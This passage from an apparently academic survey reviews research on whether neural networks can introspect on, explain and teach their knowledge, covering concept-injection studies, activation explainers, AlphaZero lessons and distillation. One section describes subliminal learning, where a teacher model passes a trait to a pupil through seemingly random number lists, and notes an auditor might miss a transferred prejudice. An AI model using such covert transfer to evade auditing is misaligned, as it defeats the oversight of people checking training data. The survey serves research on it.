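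If this is right, the models have a real but narrow advantage. They can predict what they would do by starting to do it, but this doesn't reveal why they would do it. The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which is much closer to the hint tests. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

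### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can describe tendencies that they have learned only from examples. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth, who was buying a condo. For each character, they randomly picked five numbers between −100 and 100, which set how much each feature of the options counted. These numbers are preferences, not the weights on the network's connections. The character chooses the option with the higher total:

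Σ preferenceᵢ × valueᵢ

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of +80 and high ceilings a weight of −40. A condo that rates 0.9 for light and 0.5 for ceiling height scores 72 − 20 = 52. One that rates 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models were shown 5,000 choices like this but never the weights. They couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

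In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature on Macbeth's behalf, then compared the replies with the preferences they had inferred from the models' own choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For versions of the models that had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

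Both networks could report some of what they had learned as numbers, though nobody had extracted a rule from either. The reports were rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. But when the researchers also trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

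This extra training also improved the models' reports about preferences nobody had trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This improvement is weaker evidence of privileged access, because those preferences probably resemble most people's, so an outsider could guess many of them.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined their own workings. While learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, the models may also have learned, as a separate fact, that Macbeth likes low ceilings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an outsider can work out the preferences by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers knew them. The models therefore had an advantage only over someone who hadn't seen the choices.

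### Noticing an inserted concept

To test a model's reports about its current state, researchers have to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by deliberately changing the state. To find an activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

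Lindsey requires four things of a report before it counts as introspection. It must be accurate. It must depend on the inner state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must be internal, which rules out a model inferring the state from its own odd words. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. A model pushed towards "bread" might simply output the word, so asking whether it detects anything at all is more revealing. Lindsey accepts that the evidence on this last requirement is only indirect.

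With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, before it had mentioned the word. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more likely to say yes. But most trials failed, including one in which "ocean" was injected and the model said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" while denying that it had detected anything.

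In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the activations from just before the inserted word, the model wrongly accepted the word as intended. It therefore seems to check its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to say something. People made a similar mistake when they defended their choice of a photograph that psychologists had secretly switched.

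### Training a model to describe its activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three types of questions about what happens inside a network. The correct answers for the training examples came from testing the network from outside.

1. What does a feature respond to? If a pattern of activation appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
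2. What happens if someone swaps an activation? Researchers run the network on "Paris is the capital of", replace one activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes to Italy.
3. What happens if someone removes part of the input? This is a sensitivity test. The input was a multiple-choice question with a hint attached, and the model had to predict the answer without the hint.

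For the questions about features, the researchers inserted the activation into the explaining model's input as if it were a word. They trained several models to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the models on features left out of training and on full activations, which combine many features and did not appear in training.

They graded descriptions of full activations by having another model use each description to predict where in a text the pattern would be strong. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the pattern's actual strength, multiplied by 100. For the left-out features, a judge compared each description with a reference description.

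| Model giving the description | Full activations | Left-out features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the network itself | 49.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 49.3 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 33.8 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 21.1 | 70.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 38.9 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 43.3 | 40.1 |

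The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description. Llama-3.1-8B roughly matched this method after training on only 0.8% of the data, which is a practical advantage because reference descriptions are expensive to produce.

On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored far higher than Qwen or the larger Llama, which is the main evidence for privileged access to its own workings. But Llama-3.1-8B already scored 43.3 before the training, so most of its lead did not come from learning to explain. On the held-out features, the larger Llama came within about two points of Llama-3.1-8B.

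In the other two tests, Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour better than a Llama model trained on the same task. It predicted the effect of swapping its own activations exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. For predicting the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% on the hint task and hardly ever predicted that its answer would change. Untrained models fail in much the same way in hint tests, so the result suggests that training could partly correct this failure.

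### Sharing a format

Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, although the two are different networks. When Li and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the network to explain, its instruction-trained relative scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. If privileged access meant having information available only to the network itself, a related network should not be able to explain it as well as it explains itself, or better.

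Singh and colleagues regard a network's advantage in processing its own activations as a consequence of the architecture, not as evidence of introspection. They explain that a network already computes with activations in its own format, so it can process one that researchers feed back to it, while an unrelated network first has to learn a translation.

Li and colleagues' measurements support this. The more closely a model's activations resembled the target's, the better it generally described them. On one measure, the similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 21% for the 70B model and almost nothing for Qwen. The 70B model needed an extra layer to translate the activations. It scored 12.6 when that layer started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two formats. The better translation improved its score without giving it any more access to the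 smaller network.

A shared format can't explain the hint results, because the explaining model receives only text in that test, not activations. A copy of Qwen probably predicts how Qwen would answer without the hint by working out the answer much as Qwen would, much like the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. This may also explain much of the performance on the swapping test. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the swapped activation, it still got 59.9% exactly right, more than Llama did with the activation.

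According to Singh and colleagues, Song and co-authors (2025) proposed a stricter standard, under which a model must report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. They found that some apparent successes fail this test. In an earlier paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and two of the same co-authors reported the negative finding stated in the title.

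The hint predictions also seem to fail Song's test. Anyone can delete the hint and run Qwen again, which takes about as much computation as asking the explainer and always gives the right answer. Binder and colleagues likewise admit that running a model is easier than asking it what it would do. Self-reports would be more valuable where no easy test exists, such as when nobody knows which part of a long file to remove.

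### Clues in the input

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second, it must come from what they call second-order computation, meaning a representation about another representation, such as "my normal processing was disturbed", and not directly from the ordinary processing.

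They used the first condition to re-examine an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. After seeing labelled examples, the model sorted new sentences with accuracy well above chance. Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the input words before the network processed them. The classifier did as well as the model or better. In a related test, the groups had corresponded to whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers instead derived the groups from an arbitrary pattern of activation, the model did little better than always choosing the more common group. The groups still depended on the model's activations, but they could no longer be inferred from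 the sentences themselves.

A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same weakness. They asked models to predict how strongly a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, would persist inside them when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying the capital was Rome. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer, here "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

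### Mistaking a strange prompt for tampering

Lindsey's experiment meets the condition for privileged access, because the inserted pattern isn't in the input. But tampering with the model always made its state unusual too, so a model that detected only strangeness would have scored just as well. Singh and colleagues separated tampering from strangeness by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up constantly.

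Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials. It could report only an injection or nothing, so reporting an injection may have been a reasonable way to indicate that something was odd. The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B attributed real injections to tampering 40.2% of the time and to the prompt 37.6% of the time.

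This is good evidence that these models notice something odd without knowing its source. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders can't alter its activations. Where they inserted the pattern may also matter. In their main tests, Llama did best with insertions at layer 2 of 80, where activations are still close to the input words. Lindsey's insertions worked best about two thirds of the way through the model. A model could easily confuse a change made so close to the prompt with a change to the prompt itself.

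Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. When they inserted patterns at layer 37 of 62, the model detected about 39% of them, with no false alarms. They found "gate" features in later layers that make the model answer no by default. Many other features, each responding weakly to particular kinds of disturbance, can switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values while inserting a pattern, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

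The mechanism develops late in training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another family of models, detection became reliable only after training that compared better answers with worse ones. Naming the injected concept relies mostly on different, later parts of the network. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding, as summarised by Macar and colleagues, that models often detect a disturbance but make up the concept behind it.

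The reports therefore have a cause inside the network and aren't just produced to fit the prompt. But the mechanism seems more like an alarm than self-observation. Singh and colleagues compare such a system to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high. That rule could be perfectly reliable without representing anything about itself, so reliability can't establish second-order computation. They admit they have no direct test for such computation.

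For the opacity argument, their second condition matters less than the first. A rejected applicant needs the bank's model to report accurately what led to the refusal, and it makes little difference to her whether the report came from a representation of a representation. The more serious limitation is that an alarm for something unusual doesn't explain why a loan application failed.

Models may also register more than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers clearly registered the injection. Showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection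 is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

Even then, the Qwen model's answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts it had received, out of the about 3.2 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly. But the experiment shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that nothing happened inside it.

### Whether the explainer is the network

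Li and colleagues trained a copy of each network to describe the original, which they left unchanged. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the copy, which then describes the network it used to be. Researchers also choose which activation the copy describes. Since the training answers come from outside tests, the copy could be seen as a new kind of extraction program built from the network it examines.

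In 2025, Karvonen and co-authors introduced a more general tool, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations that researchers give them. The point about shared formats applies to them too. Their answers may also be fluent but leave out the explanation, as happened with the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues later tried on models' odd mistakes.

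Who explains the decision matters to the opacity argument, which lets a network explain itself only after rule extraction, though it makes no difference to the applicant as long as the explanation is true. Li and colleagues' explainers are an intermediate case, because outsiders wrote descriptions of some features and the copy then described others it had never seen. In a sample of 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, only about 28% were clear mistakes by the copy. Many of the others scored zero because the reference description was poor.

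Minsky thought that human self-knowledge also comes from rough models that the brain learns of itself. By that standard, a network with a built-in trained explainer would have about as much claim to self-knowledge as a person. The models that Binder's and Plunkett's teams trained come closer to having one than Li's copies do, because the same weights produced both the behaviour and the report.

### What is left of premise 2

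The opacity argument's second premise is that a network cannot state knowledge distributed over its weights. Plunkett and colleagues' models stated such knowledge, roughly at first and fairly accurately after training, so the premise is false as a general claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists privileged access among the field's hypotheses, but refuting the premise only requires a network to report correctly what it has learned, even if an outsider could discover the same thing.

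The premise has held up better in its narrower form, that a network can't state how it arrived at a particular answer. The trained Qwen model could usually report correctly whether a hint had changed its answer, and so could identify a real cause of a particular decision. But someone had to ask about the hint, and the model had learned to answer from examples that researchers produced by removing hints. None of these experiments had a network describe the steps of its own calculation, such as the two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59.

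Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best models may do better. Training improved self-reports in nearly every study that tried it, which suggests that the way networks store knowledge does not set the remaining limits. But researchers can train and grade these reports only where they have another way to find the right answer, and they don't yet have one for most of what a large language model does.

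## Whether a network can teach what it knows

A network has taught a pupil something if the pupil can afterwards do alone what it could not do before. Testing the pupil is enough to show this, so there is no need to look inside the network. A clerk who runs every loan file past the bank's network may make excellent decisions with its help, but it has not taught him to make them if, when the network is down, he does no better than he did before he started using it.

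In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a test of this kind as the highest of three standards for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes. A weak learner improves at its task by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner communicates what it has learned to people, who then perform measurably better. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) adds that they must do better than people who study the same data on their own. If the bank's program learned rules from old loan files, clerks who read the rules would have to do better than clerks who read only the files.

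Rule extraction usually aims only at the strong standard. Craven and Shavlik, for instance, judged how readable TREPAN's trees were by counting the questions in them. To meet the ultra-strong standard, they would have had to test whether biologists got better at recognising promoters when given the trees. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues explain in *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018) why few researchers did this. Accuracy was easier to measure than comprehensibility, so definitions of machine learning in the 1990s kept only accuracy, which ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

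### Rules that help and rules that harm

Muggleton and colleagues then ran the experiment. Their program, which was not a neural network, searched for logical rules that fit a set of examples, so it could state what it had learned. The people in the study couldn't work out a concept about relations between things from the examples alone, but they could apply the program's definition correctly once they had it, which suggests that people can easily learn some ideas from an explanation that they would struggle to discover themselves.

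The result did not carry over to every rule. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) used a similar program to teach people a game. They measured the effect of explanations as the accuracy of people who received them minus the accuracy of people who studied the same kind of examples without them, so a negative score means that the explanations did harm.

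The game was noughts and crosses, disguised so that people couldn't simply use what they already knew. Players took turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine more and then answered another 15. During training, both groups found out which move was right, but only one group saw words and pictures explaining why, based on the program's rules.

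A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can then block only one. The rule for winning in three moves is longer and takes seven clauses to write out. It requires a move that makes exactly one pair, followed by a move that leads to a position where the two-move rule applies.

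Ai and colleagues compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. On positions winnable in two moves, those who received explanations did better (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). On positions winnable in three, those who received explanations got worse (p = 0.005) and ended up behind those who had none. On positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no significant difference.

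Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule does harm if it is too big for people to learn, because they learn and apply only part of it. It doesn't help if following it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, as when a player can win in one move. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group rarely expressed the equivalent of more than two clauses, and a group of students expressed about four. The longest rule needs seven.

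The harm is believable, but the window is still a hypothesis, because Ai and colleagues estimated its size from the same people whose results it was meant to explain. It needs testing on others. The analysis also left out people who had started with very high or very low scores, which left 58. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm, perhaps because the adults already knew the game.

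If the window is real, large extracted rule sets are poorly suited to teaching people. Thrun's 10,000 rules for a robot arm were all true of the network, but a person who tried to learn them might well end up worse at steering the arm. One remedy is to teach in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) points out that a pupil who can reuse an earlier concept has a smaller rule left to learn.

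A language model can write an explanation in whatever style suits the pupil, but this may not be enough to teach them. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing what to find out next. Models have improved a good deal since then. A trial of a newer model would still have to test pupils without access to it, since good work done with its help might be the model's.

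### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and it can't produce language. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in it that people didn't have, and then to teach people those ideas. They prepared the lessons in four steps.

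1. Find a pattern. They took positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself. For each one, the search gives a best line of play and several inferior ones. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that scores the network's activations higher at every step t of the best line: v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ are the activations along the best line and z⁻ those along an inferior one. Among the lists that satisfy this, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.
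2. Collect puzzles. They searched for other positions in which the same v separates the best line from a worse one. If v stands for an idea, these puzzles should all depend on it.
3. Check that another network can learn the pattern. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Check that the pattern is new. They kept it only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than those from human games, which ruled out a further 27.1%.

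The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
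| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 patterns, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, lets a pawn chase it away, and retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king, though it looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this pattern before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

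The grandmasters saw no names or descriptions of the patterns. They learned from examples, as the players in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account do. Schut and colleagues could themselves describe one of the patterns only roughly, as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims.

The study had only four pupils, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It also lacks the comparison that the ultra-strong standard requires, a group that studied the puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may simply have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players, because they look for unobvious moves all the time. A control group taught with surprising moves from unrelated positions would have helped to show whether this happened.

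### Distillation

The earlier version of AlphaZero that served as a test pupil learned by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. For each position x, the teacher T and the pupil S both assign a probability to every legal move m. Training adjusts the pupil's weights to reduce this loss:

Σₓ Σₘ T(m|x) × ln[T(m|x) / S(m|x)]

Suppose a position has three moves, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pupil that gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.70. If the pupil matches the teacher exactly, its loss is zero. The teacher's probabilities are more informative than the right answer alone, because they also show that the second move is twice as promising as the third. But they don't include the reasons for these ratings, and the loss formula has no term for reasons.

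Even so, the pupil learned quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, it played new puzzles of the same kind as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. It improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the choice of examples mattered.

This counts as teaching when judged by what the pupil can do afterwards. It is an easy case, because the pupil was an earlier version of the teacher and would have gained the same ability with more training. Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes as faithfully as its skill, and the pupil cannot distinguish the two.

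### A love of cats passed on in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then train a second model on the rest without telling it anything about cats. When they ask this second model for its favourite animal, the reply is sometimes "cat", and may be enthusiastic.

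The numbers aren't quite as random as they look, because having cats in its instructions slightly changes which digits a model tends to produce. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the pupil picks up the trait from the points in the lists where its output would have differed from the teacher's. If training skips those points, the effect disappears.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in the open models they studied. It depends on LoRA, a cheap training method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns only an addition to them:

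W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits its complexity. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a liking for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at ranks far from the best one and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

Subliminal learning also depended on the opening instruction. In one test, the pupil trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT, though it was a Qwen model. With the same instruction, it named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. With no instruction, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without the training. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an artefact of the training method. They can't extend this conclusion to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found it, because OpenAI doesn't reveal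 how it trains them for customers.

Even where the effect is strong, it would be odd to say that the first model taught the second to love cats. A person could study all 10,000 lists and learn nothing about cats, because the lists aren't about cats. The second model picks up the trait as a side effect of imitating the first. AlphaZero's puzzles, by contrast, contain the plans they teach, which is why the same kind of puzzle could teach both a network and a world champion. So testing the pupil isn't quite enough to show that teaching took place. The pupil must also have learned from the content of the lesson.

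The distinction matters for auditing. If a bank distils its lending network from another organisation's, an auditor can check the training files for unfair decisions. But if a prejudice could pass between networks the way the preference for cats does, without appearing in the content of the files, the auditor could read every file and not detect it.

### Explanations from a stronger model

Language models can also teach each other in words. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had large models explain reasoning problems to smaller ones. At first, the large model gave the small one facts relevant to the question it was answering, without giving away the answer. On one set of questions, a small model answered 58% correctly using its own explanations and 63% using a larger model's. Explanations written by people helped more.

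To see whether the pupil had learned from the explanations, the researchers also tested it on new questions without them. In each of five rounds, a model with 65 billion parameters explained two sample questions to a pupil with seven billion. The pupil's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6%. When it saw sample questions with only their answers, it reached 59%. So more than half the improvement came from the examples, and the explanations added 2.6 points. When the pupil wrote the explanations itself, its accuracy fell from round to round, possibly because it was learning from its own bad reasoning.

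These models were weak by today's standards, so we can't infer much from the size of the gain about what current models could do. The pupil's weights also never changed, so it could use what it was taught only while the explained examples remained in its input.

Saha and colleagues also showed that a teacher does better if it can predict how its pupil will answer. From a few samples of the pupil's work, the teacher estimated how confident the pupil would be in the right answer with and without an explanation, and explained the questions where the difference was largest. The pupil's accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, and fell to 63% when it explained them all, because some of its explanations were wrong. The teacher had the correct answers in this test. Choosing which questions to explain helped much less when it had to rely on its own answers.

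The same skill can also harm the pupil. When the teacher started with the questions where it expected its explanations to help least, the pupil's accuracy had fallen to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of the questions. As in the island game, the pupil would have done better without being taught.

### When two minds share too little

Some people doubt that explanation can keep up with what machines know. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that it may fail even if both sides are honest, willing and able to communicate perfectly. They treat explaining as a search. The explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the pupil. It tries its concepts one at a time until it finds one the pupil knows, and then builds a bridge from there to the new idea. If all its concepts connect to each other, the average number of attempts is

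N / (K + 1)

An expert with 300 concepts, 10 of them in common with the learner, needs about 27 attempts to find a shared one. With 600 concepts and the same 10 in common, the expert needs about 55, so knowing more can make explaining harder.

The explainer also doesn't know how much it shares with the pupil. If it starts by treating every amount as equally likely, its first attempt has a one in two chance of success. A failure suggests that they have less in common, and the chance drops to about one in three. Once the likely benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, it makes sense to give up, even though they may share a concept that the explainer hasn't tried. The pupil must then take the answer on trust or do without it.

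The argument is valid, but the explainer it describes is a poor teacher because it picks concepts without considering the pupil. The teacher in Saha and colleagues' experiment used what it knew about the pupil to decide what to explain. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that a pupil can follow a chain of ideas of any length, since Ai and colleagues' participants couldn't manage seven clauses.

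Truong and colleagues add that AI systems represent knowledge differently from people, which makes common ground harder to find. Their formula accounts for this only in so far as it makes K smaller. Chess provides some evidence of this difference. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may still have contained the ideas in a form that their method couldn't read.

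The grandmasters' results suggest that such a difference need not prevent teaching. Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters worked examples and left them to make the connections themselves, without first looking for a shared concept to start from. This worked partly because the grandmasters already knew so much chess, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same puzzles. The selection was also favourable, because the researchers had discarded nearly all the patterns they found before any human saw them. Even then, the grandmasters missed more than half the puzzles. So some of what AlphaZero knows can be taught to people who think about chess differently, but a great deal of it may not be teachable.

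### Skills without statements

The third premise of the opacity argument, that teaching requires knowledge the teacher can state, is false for skills. AlphaZero produces no verbal explanations, yet another network learned from it by distillation. The grandmasters very likely learned from it too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Researchers had to search AlphaZero's activations and choose the puzzles, so a defender of the premise could reply that AlphaZero didn't teach anyone. The researchers do deserve much of the credit, but they extracted lists of numbers and some chess positions, whereas the argument says that someone must first extract explicit rules. Chess players had also already been learning from AlphaZero by going through its games and picking out patterns themselves.

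The premise is more plausible when examples aren't enough to teach something. Participants in Muggleton and colleagues' study needed the definition because the examples weren't enough for them. Reasons are even harder to teach by example. A young doctor could learn MYCIN's tetracycline rule from many prescriptions, but not the reason for it. To teach the reason, a network has to be able to state it. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture stated its reasoning in steps that mathematicians could follow.

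## Learning by being told

Learning by being told means changing one's behaviour in response to a statement, without a set of examples. For example, when a bank manager tells a clerk to ignore missed payments that are more than five years old, the clerk applies the new policy to the next file. To make the same change in an ordinary network, the bank would have to collect files decided under the new policy and train the network on them.

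Taking an instruction is the simplest kind of learning from discussion, because the learner doesn't have to argue back.

### McCarthy's advice taker

In December 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. He wanted people to be able to improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", without knowing much about how it worked or what it already knew (McCarthy, 1960, *Programs with Common Sense*).

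McCarthy's example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program's memory holds sentences in logical notation stating that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. From these the program deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Changing the sentence about the car's location would change the plan without any reprogramming. McCarthy wanted to instruct the program mostly with facts, because it can combine a new fact with those it already has, whereas a command only sets out steps.

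He doubted that networks, or several other designs of the time, could learn in this way, because a change in behaviour that is small when described in words may have no simple counterpart in the machinery. He compared this to randomly changing the blueprints for an animal, which would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet. The only way he knew to express an abstract idea was in language, so he planned a system that reasoned in sentences. He also held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

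That last claim is false, because AlphaZero taught itself chess without being able to take advice. But the worry about small changes was reasonable, since nobody knows which weights to adjust in a large network to make it ignore old missed payments.

### Compiling rules into weights

KBANN, the program that built the networks from which Towell and Shavlik extracted rules, avoids this problem by putting the rules in before training, when the designer still knows what each unit stands for. As Shavlik (1992) explains in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, facts become inputs, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and the final conclusion becomes the output.

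Suppose the bank approves applicants who are solvent and reliable. They are solvent if they have a steady income and low debts, and reliable if they have no missed payments and have been customers for three years. KBANN would create hidden units for "solvent" and "reliable". If each link has a weight of 4 and each unit a threshold of 6, two conditions together give 8, which fires the unit, but one gives only 4, which doesn't. KBANN also adds links with a weight of zero, for instance from home ownership to "solvent". These links have no effect at first, but training can strengthen them if the rules left out something that matters.

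When training examples were scarce, networks that started from imperfect rules did better on new cases than networks that started from random weights. With enough examples, the advantage disappeared. Shavlik therefore describes a set of rules as being "worth" a certain number of examples. His colleague Geoffrey Towell deliberately damaged a set of rules and found that it still helped until he had added about 50% more conditions, all spurious, or deleted about 25% of the real ones. Training is evidently better at discarding false conditions than at finding missing ones.

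A rule inserted this way is only a starting point, and training may override it. This helps if the rule is a rough guess, but not if it is a legal requirement.

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) applied the idea to a network that learns by trial and error. An observer watches the network and occasionally makes suggestions in a simple programming language. A program then builds these suggestions into the network. Good advice given at any stage of training increased the network's rewards, and further advice could increase them again.

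### Instructions held as activations

In all these systems, a separate program has to translate the rule into weights. Noelle and Cottrell (1995), in *A Connectionist Model Of Instruction Following*, also objected that training changes what the weights represent in ways that are hard to predict, which generally makes it impossible to insert a new instruction afterwards. One remedy was to extract the network's rules, reset the weights to match them exactly, and then add the new rule. But extraction loses the finer distinctions the network has learned from examples. The opacity argument was roughly right for networks like these, because they could take new instructions only after someone had extracted their rules.

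Noelle and Cottrell instead left the weights unchanged and held the instruction as a pattern of activation. One part of their network processed an instruction symbol by symbol and produced this pattern, which they called the plan, over a small group of units. They froze the plan and fed it to the other part along with each input, so the same input could lead to different outputs under different plans.

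They first tested this with sets of three rules, such as "when you see rock, say paper". Each of the three inputs can go with any of three answers, which makes 27 possible sets, and each set can be given in six orders, which makes 162 possible instructions. They trained the network on some of these, adjusting its weights based on its answers. Then they stopped training and gave it instructions it had never seen. It scored well above the 33% expected from guessing. It could not have relied on general knowledge about rocks, because the right answer to "rock" depended entirely on the instruction.

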